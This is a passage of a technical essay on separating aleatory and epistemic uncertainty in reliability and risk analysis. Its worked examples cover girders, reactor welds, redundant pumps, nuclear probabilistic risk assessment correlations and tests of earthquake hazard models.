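No simulation is necessary in the example from Li and colleagues, in which load and strength are both normally distributed. Suppose a designer plans to buy a girder from a steelworks whose girders have a mean strength $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 10. The load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. For a known $\mu$, the failure probability is

$$\alpha(\mu) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu - 20}{\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2}}\right),$$

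where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\mu = 50$, this gives 0.00267, the 0.27% of earlier sections.

Now suppose the designer has tested only a few girders, so $\mu$ is itself uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean 50 and standard deviation 5.

| Mean strength of the works' girders | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032 |
| 45 | 0.010 |
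| 50 | 0.0027 |
| 55 | 0.0006 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

The average failure probability is now about 0.0058, more than twice the value at the best estimate of $\mu$. The 95th percentile is about 0.022, because there is a 5% chance that $\mu$ is below 41.8. The designer can use decision theory to choose whether to act on the average or on a high percentile.

The average rises because a lower mean strength increases the failure probability more than an equally higher one reduces it. If the mean strength is 5 lower than expected, the failure probability goes up by about 0.0075, but if it is 5 higher, the failure probability goes down by only about 0.0021. The curve $\alpha(\mu)$ is convex when $\mu$ is above 20, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. The inequality would reverse if girders were usually too weak for the load, because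 the curve is concave there. The coin example has no gap because the chance of tails, $1-\theta$, is linear in $\theta$.

We can also calculate the average directly by adding the variance of $\mu$ to the other two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{50 - 20}{\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2 + 5^2}}\right) \approx 0.0058.$$

This is exactly the failure probability for girders with a known mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so the average doesn't depend on how much of that spread comes from not knowing $\mu$ and how much from differences between girders.

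Li and colleagues go further and treat the means and standard deviations of both strength and load as unknown, each with a standard deviation equal to 20% of its expected value. From a million samples, they find an average failure probability of 0.022, with the middle 95% of values between about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and 0.16. They then update on five measurements of strength and five of load. The measured loads average 31, far above the expected 20, and the middle 95% range becomes 0.0037 to 0.24.

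Li and colleagues describe the ranges as narrower after the update, which is true only in relative terms. The ratio between the two ends falls from about 7 million to about 63, and the standard deviation also falls relative to the mean, but the difference between the ends grows from 0.16 to 0.23. The update is informative because the data have mostly ruled out very small failure probabilities, but that gives little reassurance.

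### Changing the labels on a reactor weld

Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested how much the results of a nested simulation depend on which inputs are classified as aleatory and which as epistemic. They modelled a weld in the piping of a pressurised-water reactor as part of US research on extending the lives of nuclear plants. Hot water and stress together can crack the weld. The model's output is the pressure at which the weld would rupture after 60 years.

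The model has three steps. It first draws the time at which a crack starts. The probability that this has happened by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^\gamma}, \qquad \eta = A\,\sigma^{n}\,e^{Q/RT}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress, $T$ is the temperature, $R$ is the gas constant, and the other symbols are fitted. The exponent $n$ is about $-7$, so doubling the stress divides the time until cracks start by about 128. Most of the stress is residual stress from welding. This residual stress has a mean of 330 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 110 MPa.

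The model then calculates how fast the crack grows, which depends on the temperature and the concentration of stress at its tip. Finally, it calculates the rupture pressure from the crack's depth and the flow stress, a measure of the stress the metal can carry before it deforms freely. A deeper crack lowers the rupture pressure, which drops to zero once the crack goes through the wall.

Unwin and colleagues ran eight versions of the simulation. In the first seven, each input kept the same distribution and only its label changed.

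| Version | Inputs in the outer, epistemic loop |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | All the main inputs |
| 3 | Residual stress and flow stress |
| 4 | Residual stress, flow stress and two exponents, one for crack initiation and one for growth |
| 5 | The two exponents |
| 6 | Residual stress |
| 7 | Flow stress |
| 8 | Parameters of the residual-stress and flow-stress distributions |

Even in version 2, the inner loop still included both the random draw that determines when a crack starts and the crack's position around the pipe. Each version used 3,000 outer draws with 3,000 inner draws for each, giving 9 million rupture pressures.

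The researchers summarised the results in four ways that a decision maker might use. The simplest pools all 9 million pressures and ignores the labels. The pooled curves for the first seven versions are indistinguishable. Within 60 years, a crack starts in 96.17% to 96.26% of runs and goes through the wall in about 17%. As Unwin and colleagues acknowledge, this agreement is almost guaranteed. Pooling averages over everything, as the girder's average failure probability did, so moving an input from one loop to the other can change only the sampling error.

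The next summary shows how the mean rupture pressure varies across outer draws, and it depends heavily on the labels. A cautious engineer might use the pressure that the mean exceeds with 95% probability, but that figure differs by more than 30 MPa between versions, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 MPa. The curves fall into two groups, depending mainly on whether the residual stress is in the outer loop.

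Unwin and colleagues also calculated low percentiles within each outer draw, hoping that a doubly cautious figure would be more stable. The 5th percentile was often zero because so many cracks had gone through the wall, which made the versions hard to compare. The 25th percentile of the 25th percentiles varied less than the cautious figure based on means, but still too much for them to call it robust. Finally, they made scatter plots of the pressures from ten outer draws side by side. The plots show both kinds of spread but don't give the decision maker a number, and they too look different when the labels change.

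Unwin and colleagues conclude that if analysts separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty, the insights that support decisions are unlikely in general to hold when an uncertainty is reclassified. For example, with the differences between girders in the inner loop, the girder's failure probability has a 95th percentile of 0.022 and a 99th of 0.044. Moving those differences to the outer loop lowers the 95th percentile to 0.0019 and raises the 99th to 0.16, while the average stays at 0.0058.

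The labels need not be arbitrary. The inner-loop calculation suits a designer who hasn't bought the girder yet, and the outer-loop calculation suits an owner whose girder is already in place. Unwin and colleagues ask for a more consistent and defensible basis for classifying inputs. Deciding what counts as an occasion before classifying them provides much of that basis.

### What the bounds mean

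A nested simulation typically produces a central curve with an upper and a lower bound, which look like confidence limits. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that this can mislead people about how confident they should be in the estimated probability. Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, make the argument with a pipe that leaks when a crack has grown through its wall:

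$$T_{\text{leak}} = T_{\text{start}} + \frac{W}{R}.$$

The wall thickness $W$ is 40 mm. The growth rate $R$ averages 5 mm a month, so a crack usually takes about eight months to grow through the wall. The crack's start time varies much more and follows a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 480 months.

Suppose we want the probability of a leak by month 400, which is about 0.42. The modeller can put either variable in the outer loop. Alternatively, as Jyrkama and Pandey also do, the modeller can keep both in the inner loop and treat the shape parameter as unknown, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average probability is about the same in all three cases, but the bounds are very different.

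| Quantity in the outer loop | 5th to 95th percentile of the leak probability |
|---|---|
| Time at which the crack starts | 0 to 1 |
| Growth rate of the crack | 0.41 to 0.42 |
| Shape parameter | 0.37 to 0.47 |

Jyrkama and Pandey argue that when the modeller knows both distributions exactly, the leak probability is a fixed number, and the only doubt about it is the error from running a limited number of simulations. The bounds in the first two rows, which they call sensitivity bounds, show how much the probability would change if the modeller learned the crack's start time or growth rate. Only the third row describes uncertainty about the probability itself, because the distribution is unknown in that case. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* therefore gives the rule that ordinary uncertain inputs belong in the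 inner loop and the uncertain parameters of their distributions belong in the outer one.

The warning is sound, but the rule seems too strict for a structure that already exists. The strength of an installed girder is an ordinary input, but it belongs in the outer loop because it is fixed. Describing a wide distribution of $\alpha$ as poor confidence in the calculation would still be misleading, since a million more runs wouldn't narrow it. An engineer who publishes such bounds should therefore list the outer-loop quantities beside them.

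### Should a fixed unknown have a probability?

Some risk analysts object to assigning probabilities to the fixed unknowns, as all these calculations do. In *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, Dubois complains that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information, and he disputes the Bayesian claim that a single distribution can represent either. Ferson and Ginzburg state a similar view in the title of their 1996 paper, *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty* (2007), an interval that contains the true value represents epistemic uncertainty more faithfully.

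The objection is that using a probability distribution requires assuming more than the analyst knows. Suppose an expert can say only that the works' mean strength is between 45 and 55. Using a flat distribution over that range adds the assumption that the mean is as likely to be above 50 as below it, which the expert did not say.

These extra claims can add up. If ten unknown errors each lie between −1 and 1, their sum could be anywhere from −10 to 10. If we also give each error a flat distribution and treat the errors as independent, the sum has a 95% chance of being between about −3.6 and 3.6. This narrower range relies on the errors mostly cancelling. A Bayesian can reply that the cancellation comes from the assumption of independence, and that an analyst who suspects a common cause should model it. But the expert may not be able to judge the dependence either.

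*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) gives a more troubling example. Satellite operators estimate how far apart two satellites will be when they pass, then calculate the probability of a collision. Suppose the best estimate is a direct hit, and the satellites collide if their centres come within 10 metres. With a flat prior and a tracking error of 5 metres in each of two directions, the probability of a collision is about 86%. If the error is 100 metres, the probability is only 0.5%. This effect, where less precise tracking makes a collision look less likely, is known as probability dilution.

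The 0.5% is a coherent degree of belief for someone who starts with a flat prior, because most of the positions consistent with poor data are misses. But reading it as evidence of safety is dangerous. Separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty helps, because the 0.5% average doesn't show how much of the uncertainty better tracking could remove. If the satellites' paths are fixed, the collision probability given those paths is either 0 or 1, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic and better tracking could remove it.

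Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, see no reason to exclude probability for epistemic uncertainty, and say that most other writers agree. They justify using it by the Bayesian view that probability is a degree of belief, and because it is practical. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that began with about 370 publications, also find that probabilistic methods still predominate, though they consider fuzzy and evidence-based methods particularly suited to vagueness and epistemic uncertainty.

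### Intervals, fuzzy sets and distributions compared

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution the analyst considers possible for a varying quantity. In a parametric p-box, the distribution's form is known, but its parameters are known only to lie within intervals. A distribution-free p-box allows any distribution between the two curves. Either way, the failure probability becomes an interval. To calculate it for a parametric p-box, the engineer replaces the outer sampling loop with a search for the parameter values that give the lowest and highest failure probabilities. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) uses surrogate models in this search to reduce the number of time-consuming model runs.

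Li and colleagues apply both kinds of p-box to the load and capacity example. They let the mean strength range from 45 to 55 and its standard deviation from 9 to 11, and the mean load from 18 to 22 and its standard deviation from 3 to 5. The parametric p-box gives a failure probability between 0.00005 and 0.028, and the distribution-free one gives nearly the same range, 0.00004 to 0.030. They found the parametric limits by taking the extremes of a million random samples, which can miss the most extreme combinations of parameters. Calculating the failure probability directly for the worst combination gives 0.0285.

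A fuzzy probability model adds detail within the interval. The analyst gives each possible parameter value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which is not a probability. The memberships often form a triangle with its peak at the best estimate. Cutting the triangle at different heights gives nested intervals, and the analyst runs the same search on each. In the same example, the failure probability is 0.00267 at the peak, ranges from about 0.0005 to 0.010 halfway up, and covers almost the whole p-box range at the base. These nested ranges show how much the range of failure probability would narrow if the analyst could narrow the inputs.

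Li and colleagues' Bayesian range, with an upper end of 0.16, looks much wider than their p-box range, but its inputs were also wider. Their prior puts about 61% of its probability on mean strengths outside the p-box limits of 45 and 55. For a fairer comparison, suppose that only the mean strength is unknown and it lies between 45 and 55.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Failure probability | How new data enter |
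|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric p-box | The limits | 0.0006 to 0.010 | No built-in rule |
| Fuzzy probability | The limits, a best value and a membership function | 0.0027 at the peak, 0.0013 to 0.0053 halfway, 0.0006 to 0.010 at the base | No built-in rule |
| Bayesian model with a flat prior | A full distribution | Average 0.0035, 5th to 95th percentile 0.0007 to 0.009 | Bayes' theorem |

Only the Bayesian model gives an average failure probability, and that average depends on the flat prior. A different distribution over the same limits could give any average from 0.0006 to 0.010, the same range the p-box gives. For someone who can defend only the limits, reporting the p-box is more honest.

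Li and colleagues think the main drawback of interval and fuzzy models is that they have no rule for incorporating new data. One way around this is to use a set of priors and update each of them. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) does this for two power lines that sometimes fail together. According to national statistics, between 10% and 20% of failures are double, and these two lines had 11 failures in 12 years, 3 of them double. The updated set gives an expected rate of between 0.19 and 0.24 double failures a year. The analyst still has to choose how quickly the data should outweigh the priors.

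Another option is to start with intervals and switch to distributions when data arrive. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026) does this for a NASA benchmark based on a launch vehicle. The benchmark gives only the limits of eight fixed but unknown quantities, and the framework uses 50 observations to calculate a posterior distribution for each.

Li and colleagues recommend matching the method to the available information and the decision. An ordinary calculation that ignores epistemic uncertainty is at most a starting point. If information is scarce and the engineer needs only a worst case, a p-box may be enough. If the p-box gives too wide a range to be useful, a fuzzy analysis can show whether narrowing the inputs would help. If narrowing them hardly changes the upper limit, an engineer who cares only about that limit gains little from more data.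 If the limit does change, the next step is to collect data and build a Bayesian model, which takes more computation. For critical decisions, they suggest trying several methods and checking whether their conclusions agree.

Their second example, a ten-metre-wide foundation on soil, shows a weakness in starting with intervals. The ordinary calculation gives a failure probability of 0.039, the p-box gives 0.003 to 0.22, and the Bayesian model gives an average of 0.053. After the Bayesian model is updated with five soil measurements, its 95% range becomes 0.11 to 0.55, much of it above the p-box's upper bound. Using an interval avoids assuming which values inside it are likelier, but still treats values outside it as impossible. The p-box used an interval of 19 to 21 kilonewtons per cubic metre for the soil's mean unit weight, and all five measurements were below 19.

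## When several events depend on the same unknown

The average failure probability of a single girder stayed at 0.0058 however the modeller divided the spread between fixed unknowns and varying quantities. But the division matters when two or more events depend on the same unknown, because learning the outcome of one changes the probability of the others. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this effect more important than knowing which uncertainties can be reduced. They illustrate it with two simple examples, one about a system of components and one about reliability over time.

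Suppose that events $A$ and $B$ each have probability $p(\theta)$ and are independent once we know $\theta$. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)^2\,P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mathbb{E}[p]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The last step only rearranges the definition of variance. An analyst who multiplies the two average probabilities gets $\mathbb{E}[p]^2$ and leaves out $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, which is never negative.

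The mystery coin lands tails with an average probability of 0.255, and squaring that gives 0.065 for two tails in a row. The correct probability is 0.125, the average of the two possible coins' probabilities of landing tails twice (0.25 and 0.0001). The difference of 0.060 is the variance in the probability of tails between the two coins.

As with the earlier sequences of heads and tails, the tosses are dependent only for someone who doesn't know which coin it is.

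### Redundant pumps

A plant has two pumps of the same model, and either one can supply all the water the plant needs. The engineer isn't sure how reliable the pumps are. The engineer assigns probability 0.9 to each pump failing to start once in 1,000 attempts, and probability 0.1 to a design flaw that makes each fail once in 10. Given either failure rate, the pumps fail independently.

The average failure probability of one pump is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, and squaring it gives 0.00012. The probability that both fail is really

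$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = 0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.00100,$$

which is about eight times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed design. If one pump fails to start, the probability of a flaw jumps from 0.1 to 0.92, and the probability that the other pump fails too rises from about 1% to about 9%.

The error from multiplying averages grows as the plant adds pumps. A third pump of the same model would make a total failure only 10 times less likely, whereas multiplying averages gives about 92 times. Buying the second pump from another manufacturer could help more. Suppose that pump's failure probability has the same two possible values, but finding a flaw in one design wouldn't change the probability of a flaw in the other. The pumps then don't share an unknown, so the probability that both fail is 0.00012, even though neither pump is more reliable than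 before.

Now suppose the plant needs both pumps, so that the system fails if either one does. Its failure probability is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2] = 0.0218 - 0.0010 = 0.0208.$$

Treating the pumps as independent gives 0.0217, so the shared unknown lowers the failure probability by about 4%. The expected number of pump failures is the same in both calculations, but with a shared unknown more of them happen together, so there are fewer occasions when at least one pump fails. Ignoring the shared unknown therefore slightly overestimates the failure probability for this system and dangerously underestimates it for the redundant one.

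If the two events have different probabilities, $p_A$ and $p_B$, their covariance takes the place of the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the engineer learns that exactly one of the two pumps has the flaw, but not which. Both pumps then fail with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Each pump has an average failure probability of 0.0505, so multiplying the averages would give 0.0026 instead.

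### Surviving many years

The same error can arise over time. If $p$ is the yearly failure probability given the fixed unknowns, and the years are otherwise independent, then

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ years}) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big] \ \ge\ \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n.$$

This is Jensen's inequality again, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$. A model that redraws the unknown every year calculates the right-hand side, so it underestimates the probability of survival.

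The mystery coin can represent a component that fails if the coin lands tails. If someone picked the coin again before each toss, the component would survive ten tosses with probability 0.745¹⁰, or about 5%. If the same coin were used for all ten tosses, the probability would be the average of 0.5¹⁰ and 0.99¹⁰, or about 45%.

The footbridge shows the same effect with more realistic numbers. We keep the earlier distributions of strength and each year's highest load, treat the load distribution as known, and assume the girder doesn't corrode.

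| | Strength redrawn every year | One strength throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in the first year | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Failure in the second year, after surviving the first | 0.27% | 0.16% |
| Failure within 50 years | 12.5% | 2.0% |

The two models agree about the first year, so a check on one year's results wouldn't expose the error. After that, each year the bridge survives is evidence that its girder isn't one of the very weak ones, so the yearly failure probability keeps falling. Corrosion would raise it, and an old bridge may need a model with both effects.

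The single-loop simulations described earlier, which draw a new $\theta$ for every run, give the right answer here only if each run covers the bridge's whole life. If the programmer draws a new strength at the start of each simulated year, the simulation wrongly treats the girder as if it were replaced every year.

### What averages out over repetition

Suppose a bettor stakes one unit on heads 100 times at even odds. If the coin is known to have a 0.745 chance of heads, the expected gain is 100 × (0.745 − 0.255) = 49 units. The expected gain is the same if one mystery coin is used throughout, but the standard deviation of the total gain is 49.5 units instead of 8.7.

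The law of total variance gives the second figure. For $n$ bets with the same coin,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total gain}) = n\,\mathbb{E}[v] + n^2\operatorname{Var}(m),$$

where $v$ is the variance of one bet with a given coin and $m$ is that coin's expected gain per bet. Here $\mathbb{E}[v]$ is 0.52 and $\operatorname{Var}(m)$ is 0.24, so the variance is 52 + 2,401 = 2,453, and its square root is 49.5. The bettor will either roughly break even, if the coin is fair, or win about 98 units. The chance of ending with a loss is about 23%, compared with less than one in ten million for the coin with a known chance.

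Dividing by the number of bets shows what repetition can and can't do.

| Number of bets | Standard deviation of the average gain per bet, chance known to be 0.745 | The same, one mystery coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 0.0087 | 0.490 |

The randomness in individual tosses averages out over many bets, but uncertainty about the coin does not, because every toss uses the same coin. If someone picked a coin at random before every toss, that uncertainty would average out too, and the standard deviation over 100 bets would go back to 8.7.

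Insurers depend on this kind of averaging. If 10,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer expects 100 claims with a standard deviation of about 10, and money for about 123 claims will be enough in 99 years out of 100. If the true rate for all the houses is instead either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal probability, the expected number of claims is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 51, and the insurer needs money for about 175 claims to be equally safe. Selling ten times as many policies would cut the standard deviation from 10% to about 3% of the expected claims if the insurer knew the rate, but would leave it at about 50% if it didn't.

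The insurer can at least change the premium at renewal, since 50 claims and 150 claims are hard to confuse and the first year will practically settle which rate is right. If the rate were already known, an unlucky year would not help the insurer set the next premium.

A fleet of identical machines has the same problem. A company that starts each of 100 of the pumps described above once should expect about 1.1 failures. Treating the pumps as independent gives a 33% chance of no failures and a 0.5% chance of five or more. Accounting for the unknown they share raises those chances to 81% and 9.8%. The company will probably see fewer failures than expected, but five or more are about 20 times as likely as they would be if the pumps were independent.

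When estimating losses across a region, the modeller has to ask whether each quantity is epistemic or aleatory and which events share it. The ground-motion model of Lavrentiadis and colleagues has several kinds of terms.

| Term | What shares it | Averages out over many sites? | Averages out over many earthquakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining scatter, $\varepsilon_{es}$ | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
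| Strength of this earthquake's shaking, $B_e$ | All sites in one earthquake | No | Yes |
| Effect of the ground at this site, $S_s$ | All earthquakes at one site | Yes | No |
| Error in the general formula, $f$ | All sites and all earthquakes | No | No |

The event term $B_e$ is aleatory, but it makes damage at different sites dependent, because an earthquake that is unusually strong for its magnitude shakes the whole city harder. An insurer whose houses are all in one city can't average out the event term within a single earthquake. Site terms do average out across the city, though slowly if neighbouring sites have similar ground. An error in the formula itself affects every house in every earthquake, so it may be the largest source of uncertainty about the insurer's total losses over many years even if it is the smallest for any one house.

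### State-of-knowledge correlation in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have known about this effect for decades and call it state-of-knowledge correlation. In a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, analysts list the combinations of failures that could damage its core and add up their frequencies. They often estimate a failure rate by pooling records from many similar components, so if the estimate for one valve is too low, it is too low for all valves of that type. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the consequences in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981).

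*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), works through an example with data from the 1981 paper. Two motor-operated valves sit in parallel, and the system fails if neither opens. The average failure probability of a valve is 0.0015, whose square is about 2.3 in a million. The average of the squared probability is 6 in a million, so ignoring the correlation makes the system look 2.7 times safer than it is. It also makes the variance of the system's failure probability about 50 times too small.

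A simulation can easily account for this correlation by drawing one failure rate per run for the whole group of similar components, rather than a separate rate for each. Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts can make an error even before this step. A large model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those below a cut-off frequency, such as one in a billion per year. If they ignore the correlation when calculating these frequencies, they may discard combinations that belong in the model.

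State-of-knowledge correlation is different from common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flood disables several components. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes physical, or "objective", dependence from dependence between the analyst's estimates. Two pumps in the same basement would be dependent even if the engineer knew their failure rates exactly, because one flood can reach both. Pumps in separate buildings can still share an uncertain failure rate. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to include both effects, because correcting for one doesn't correct for the other.

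US regulation makes some allowance for the work involved. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a 2018 guide for plants that want to change the basis of their licences, compares average risk figures with acceptance guidelines. It treats an increase in core-damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small. A plant may leave out the correlation when calculating the average only if it can show that the effect is unimportant to the decision, for example because most of the risk comes from scenarios in which no two events rely on the same parameter. Drouin and colleagues point out that proving this can take as much work as including the correlation. Their manual was still current in August 2026, when NRC's web page *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* listed the 2017 revision as the latest.

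The effect on a whole plant is often modest. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the industry-research body Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports an increase in core-damage frequency of under 10% in several plant models. One reason is that plants collect their own data on particular groups of valves or pumps, so fewer components share an estimate. Another is that common-cause failures often contribute more to the same scenarios. But EPRI notes that the correlation can matter a great deal when an accident requires several valves to rupture together.

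Kim, Park and Jang (2014), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency*, studied an accident of that kind at Korea's standard nuclear plants. Closed valves separate the high-pressure water around the reactor from low-pressure pipes. If the valves fail, the pressure can burst those pipes and the reactor loses coolant. In the most likely route, two identical motor-operated valves in series rupture and a relief valve fails to open. Including the correlation raised the estimated frequency from 1.77 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.06 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a factor of 286. If the plant's two lines of this type contribute equally, a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ a year would have removed both from the uncorrelated calculation.

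The factor of 286 follows directly from the width of the distribution that the analysts assumed for the valves' rupture rate. They used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normal, with an error factor of 50. The error factor, $EF$, is the 95th percentile divided by the median. For two components with the same lognormal rate $X$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]^2} = e^{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln EF}{1.645}.$$

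The ratio is 1.6 for an error factor of 3, about 7 for an error factor of 10, and 286 for an error factor of 50.

A correction this large is suspect. The average rupture rate in the Korean data was 0.000543 per valve per year. With an error factor of 50, more than half of $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ comes from rates above two ruptures per valve per year. The lognormal curve gives such rates a probability of only about two in a million, but they dominate the average once squared. Operators would surely have noticed valves that burst twice a year, which means much of the factor of 286 comes from implausible rates.

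Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with a US database in which the same rupture rate has a gamma distribution with an error factor of 18.8. For a gamma distribution the ratio is $1 + 1/a$, where $a$ is the shape parameter. Here $a$ is 0.3, so the correlation raises the frequency by a factor of 4.33. A lognormal distribution with the same error factor would have raised it by a factor of about 24. The US data also gave a much lower frequency before the correlation was included, so the two estimates that include it, 5.06 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.48 × 10⁻¹² a year, differ by a factor of about 90,000. For this accident, the choice of data and distribution changes the estimated frequency far more than the correlation does.

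## Testing the model against observations

The two estimates for the Korean valve accident are so far apart that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Updating wouldn't necessarily reveal this. When the coin really had a 0.7 chance of heads, which the model didn't allow, updating only made the bettor surer of a wrong answer.

Marzocchi and Jordan call this kind of mistake ontological error and treat it as a third category beside aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A model has an ontological error if the true long-run frequency of an event falls outside the plausible range of the model's distribution for that frequency. The probability of such an error can't be calculated from the model, but comparing the model with observations can reveal it.

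### Tying a belief to a frequency

Someone who reads every probability as a degree of belief may deny that a forecast can be mistaken. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex* takes this view, arguing that a forecaster who states a distribution is only expressing uncertain opinions. The paper instead scores forecasts by the probabilities they gave to what happened. Scores can show which of two forecasters did better, but the better one may still be badly wrong.

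A belief about a single event is hard to refute. If an engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of damage this winter, neither damage nor its absence contradicts that estimate. An experimental concept removes this difficulty because it picks out exchangeable observations, which have a long-run frequency. A long record of these observations can contradict an opinion about that frequency.

A test also has to allow for observations that fall outside a correct model's forecast range by chance. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* describes a yearly forecast of carbon dioxide concentration with a range of two standard deviations either side of the central estimate. Even if the forecast distribution is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that at least one of ten yearly observations will fall outside that range. In *La fase di test di un modello di pericolosità*, slides on testing Italian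 earthquake models, Marzocchi (2023) argues that a model with no observations in the tails of its forecasts is probably overfitted.

### A test with 50 years of records

*A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan, 2021) explains the procedure using yearly volcanic ashfall, but it works the same way for earthquake shaking. Suppose we have 50 years of records from one site.

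1. Define the data set. Here it is the number of years in which shaking passed a chosen threshold, and we judge the years exchangeable.
2. Collect the models' estimates of the yearly frequency, $\varphi$. Suppose three equally weighted models give 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, so the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.065.
3. Fit a continuous distribution $p(\varphi)$ to these estimates, since the truth could also lie between or beyond them. A beta distribution is a common choice because it covers the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $ab/[(a+b)^2(a+b+1)]$, so our three models give $a \approx 2$ and $b \approx 18$.
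4. Calculate the probability of each possible count $k$ in $n$ years by averaging over the unknown frequency:

$$P(k) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\varphi^k(1-\varphi)^{n-k}\,p(\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

5. Reject the model if a count at least as extreme as the observed one has too small a probability. We use 5% here, which is only a convention.

We test the hypothesis that the true frequency is a draw from $p(\varphi)$. Marzocchi and colleagues call this the ontological null hypothesis. The results depend heavily on whether we use the whole distribution or only its average.

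| Strong years in 50 | Probability of at least this many, using only the average of 0.10 | The same, using the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 22% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 20 | About 2 in 100 million | 0.4% |

With 11 strong years, the average alone fails the test but the full distribution passes. That seems right, because someone who gave a third of the weight to a frequency of 0.18 shouldn't be very surprised to observe 0.22. Both would fail with 20 strong years.

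Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva warn in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* that testing only the mean can lead us to reject reliable models. This risk grows with the length of the record. A test of the mean would eventually reject the model if the true frequency differed at all from the model's mean of 0.10, whereas a test of the full distribution would not reject it at a true frequency of 0.20, however long the record.

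Testing only the average can also miss an error. If the mystery coin gives 70 heads in 100 tosses, the count is only about one standard deviation below the 74.5 expected from the average chance of heads. But in the bettor's model the chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.99, and 70 heads is very unlikely with either. Under the full model, the probability of a count at least as improbable as 70 is about 4 in 100,000.

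A modeller can make any model hard to reject by stating enough uncertainty. If $p(\varphi)$ were flat from 0 to 1, every count from 0 to 50 would have probability 1/51, so almost no record could count against the model and passing the test would mean little. *Probabilistic empiricism* quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos on the idea of a severe test. On their account, data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis would very probably have done worse in the test if it were false.

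### Finding enough data

The example assumes a threshold low enough for strong years to be common. Dangerous shaking is much rarer, so seismologists often combine counts from many sites. In tests of Italy's national model, MPS19, Marzocchi chose recording stations at least 30 kilometres apart and treated their exceedances as independent. They are not quite independent, because one earthquake can shake several stations. The real counts therefore vary more than the calculation allows, and the test rejects models too often. A model that passes would also pass with the extra variation included.

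MPS19 agreed with about 30 years of recordings. Marzocchi also compared it with its predecessor, MPS04, using the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the observed counts. For peak ground acceleration with an average recurrence time of 50 years, the probability under MPS19 was 65 to 111 times that under MPS04, depending on which stations he included. He found no difference in skill for shaking with a recurrence time of 475 years. The record is too short to show a difference, since each site has only about a 6% chance of such shaking in 30 years.

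The choice of data set affects which errors a test can find. Marzocchi also tested 11 component models against historical earthquakes, in seven zones and for Italy as a whole. Every model passed on the national total. The model MG2 had a p-value (the probability of data at least as extreme if the model is right) of 0.40 for Italy, but only 0.0009 in both the northern Apennines and Calabria. Its errors in different places may have partly cancelled in the national count. The tester also has to allow for the number of tests. Even if every model were right, four or five of the 88 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, but 15 did.

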